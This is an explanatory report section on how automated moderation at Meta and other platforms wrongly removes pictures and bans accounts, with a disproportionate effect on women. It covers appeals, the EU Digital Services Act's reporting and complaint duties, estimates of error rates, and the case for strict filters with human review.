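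People who find customers online lose work when fewer people see their posts. The Guardian interviewed Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding whose business depends entirely on Instagram. Instagram removed some of her pictures and kept others out of the section where new customers might find them. Wood called 2022 her worst year for business and began covering nipples in her photographs, which she finds offensive to art and to women. Counts of removed posts would not include the pictures she changed or decided not to post.

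*Instagram thinks I’m doing meth* (Elvin, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which views of Elvin's Instagram Stories fell from at least 10,000 to about 800. According to Meta's AI help tool, the account was restricted because a Story posted months earlier had promoted drug use. Elvin could find only a couple of pictures from a production set on that date, and had to appeal before seeing the removed post. Neither this case nor Wood's shows what kind of system made the decision.

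### Account penalties

Wrong flags do more damage when they add up. Meta gives accounts "strikes" for many violations and disables accounts that reach a certain number of strikes within a year. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) found that Meta's explanations conflict. One page sets the threshold for a 30-day restriction on creating content at five strikes, and another sets it at ten.

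Suppose a platform used the embedding classifier and gave a strike for every flag. A woman who posted 30 harmless photographs in a year would get between five and six strikes on average, while a man who posted the same number would get 0.2. This is only an illustration, since Meta doesn't give a strike for every violation and isn't known to use that classifier. But it shows how a difference in error rates per picture can make women more likely than men to lose their accounts.

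Platforms can suspend someone over a single post for the most serious violations. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a 21-year-old Texan whom Instagram suspended for just over two weeks under its rules on child sexual exploitation. Nobody told her which post was responsible. She wondered if the AI had reacted to a picture of her and a friend of the same age in bikini tops, because they look a little younger than they are. Stable Diffusion's stricter rule for pictures that resemble children could cause this kind of error, but there is no evidence connecting her suspension to a similar rule.

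By August 2025, more than 36,000 people had signed a petition about wrongful bans, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*, which summarizes BBC reporting. That July, Meta removed 635,000 accounts over sexualized content involving children. The share removed by mistake is unknown, but if it were 1%, about 6,350 accounts would have been wrongly removed for one of the most damaging reasons.

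The Board received more than 750 public comments on its 2026 case, many from users who said they had lost accounts over child exploitation content they had never posted. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the number can't be used to estimate an error rate.

### The work of appealing

Appeals take time even when they succeed. Meta disabled a Calgary musician's business account under its rules on child exploitation and nudity. He told CTV News that he had waited about 130 days for an answer to an appeal that Instagram said would take one or two days.

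A fast answer to an appeal can be worse than a slow one. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays Canadian news reports about Jasmine Ault, who lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts in September 2026. She stayed up for about 26 hours trying to get them back. Within minutes of appealing, she learned her case was closed and she couldn't appeal again. She could reach only chatbots, and never found out which rule her Facebook account had broken.

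Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people can often challenge a mistaken ban only through more AI. Some people who commented on the Board's case had opened new accounts just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises human support, and still got no useful help. Meta then disabled some of the new accounts because it forbids banned users from opening them.

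Meta disputes that AI has made moderation worse. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, quotes a company spokesman as saying that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than staff and find 10% more violations. The spokesman also said older AI tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Readers can't tell from the 13% figure how many mistakes there are or whom they affect.

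None of these accounts identifies the system involved, and some bans may have had nothing to do with pictures. But they show the harm a wrongful block can do, whatever kind of filter causes it.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some protection against these problems. In the text published by the Council of the EU, "content moderation" includes demotion and loss of advertising income as well as removal and suspension, so the rules still apply when a platform hides a picture instead of deleting it.

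Article 17, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for removing or demoting content or suspending an account. The explanation Ault received in Canada, "Doesn't follow our rules", would hardly meet that standard. Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on those complaints, and platforms may not rely on automated means alone. An automated system may still make the first decision. Under Article 12, services must also let users contact them by means that don't rely only on automated tools.

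The New York Times report includes a case from Portugal, where the Act applies. Camille and Calvin Hanson, who live there, taught English through accounts with almost a million followers. Meta marked the accounts for deletion for alleged fraud, rejected the couple's appeal after a week and told them they couldn't request another review. If no staff member supervised the decision on the appeal, it would be hard to reconcile with Article 20.

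Article 15 requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. They must also publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but the Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that the literal measure, correct decisions divided by all decisions, is unsuitable when violations are rare.

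On the million uploads, the embedding classifier would be right about 90.4% of the time and the similarity filter 95.1%. A filter that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time, because only 1% of the pictures break the rules.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates for these reports. The first cycle for the largest platforms covered July to December 2025. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt from reporting, which probably excludes many of the services best known for using similarity filters, such as small volunteer-run Lemmy servers. The reports may therefore contain little about how often such filters fail.

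### Error rates by group

No current platform report appears to give error rates by gender, skin tone or age, and the Act doesn't require them. The Commission's templates break down many figures by type of content and by country, and the largest platforms must give accuracy figures for each official EU language. A platform using the embedding classifier could meet these requirements without disclosing that the classifier flags women 28 times as often as men.

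Successful appeals are an imperfect substitute for a count of wrongly blocked people. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses the number of appeals and their success rate to check whether a rise in Meta's enforcement came from over-blocking. For nudity removals on Instagram that users appealed between April and June 2022, Meta restored 21% of the posts, according to the Oversight Board's 2023 decision.

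The share of all removals that were wrong could be lower or higher than this 21%, because not everyone appeals. If people with harmless posts were three times as likely to appeal as people who broke the rules, and Meta decided every appeal correctly, only about 8% of removals would have been mistakes. If wrongly blocked people were less likely to appeal, perhaps because they had given up on the process, the true share would be above 21%. The removals in the couple's case would have counted as correct until the Board intervened.

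Measuring the rates directly would not be very expensive. The audit found the gap in its web collection using about 11,000 photographs annotated for gender. A platform could draw a random sample of its own uploads, have reviewers judge which ones break the rules, and compare false positive rates between groups. The platform would need safeguards, since labels for skin tone and gender are sensitive and can be wrong. Without such a sample, people who suspect that a filter treats their group unfairly have only anecdotes as evidence.

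### The case for strict filters

Platforms also miss seriously harmful content. The OECD's *India Probes Meta Over AI Failure Allowing Child Abuse Ads on Instagram* (2026) reports that India's child rights commission opened an inquiry after Instagram's automated systems failed to block advertisements linked to child sexual exploitation. In the Oversight Board's 2026 case, an account with over 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a journalist's face under a bullseye. Meta acted on them only after she complained to employees she knew.

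Loosening a nudity filter can also hurt some of the people the change was meant to help. The Oversight Board's 2023 decision cites surveys in which 90% of the people whose intimate images were shared without consent were women. A filter that blocked fewer pictures of women might let more of these images through. Some Board members doubted that Meta could deal with such images effectively under a nudity policy that made no distinction by sex or gender.

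If the platform blocks everything the embedding classifier flags in the million uploads, it blocks about 20 harmless pictures of women for each violation it catches among them. With the similarity filter, it blocks about six. Blocking is worthwhile only if stopping one violation matters more than wrongly blocking that many harmless pictures. Many people would accept 20 blocked holiday photographs to stop one picture of child abuse, but probably not to stop one picture of a consenting adult.

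The trade-off is harder when abuse is rare. If one upload in 10,000 were a picture of abuse, and the embedding classifier caught 90% of them with the same false positive rate, it would flag about 2,000 harmless pictures of women for each picture of abuse it caught. The harm from each mistake also depends on what the platform does next. Hiding 2,000 pictures until someone has reviewed them may be defensible, but closing 2,000 accounts and accusing their owners of child exploitation would not be.

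A platform can therefore use a strict filter without immediately penalizing accounts. It could hold flagged pictures for human review, as Discord does before reporting suspected abuse, and penalize the account only if a reviewer confirms the violation. For the million uploads, the embedding classifier would send about 104,000 pictures to reviewers. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take nearly 870 hours, most of it spent clearing harmless pictures of women.
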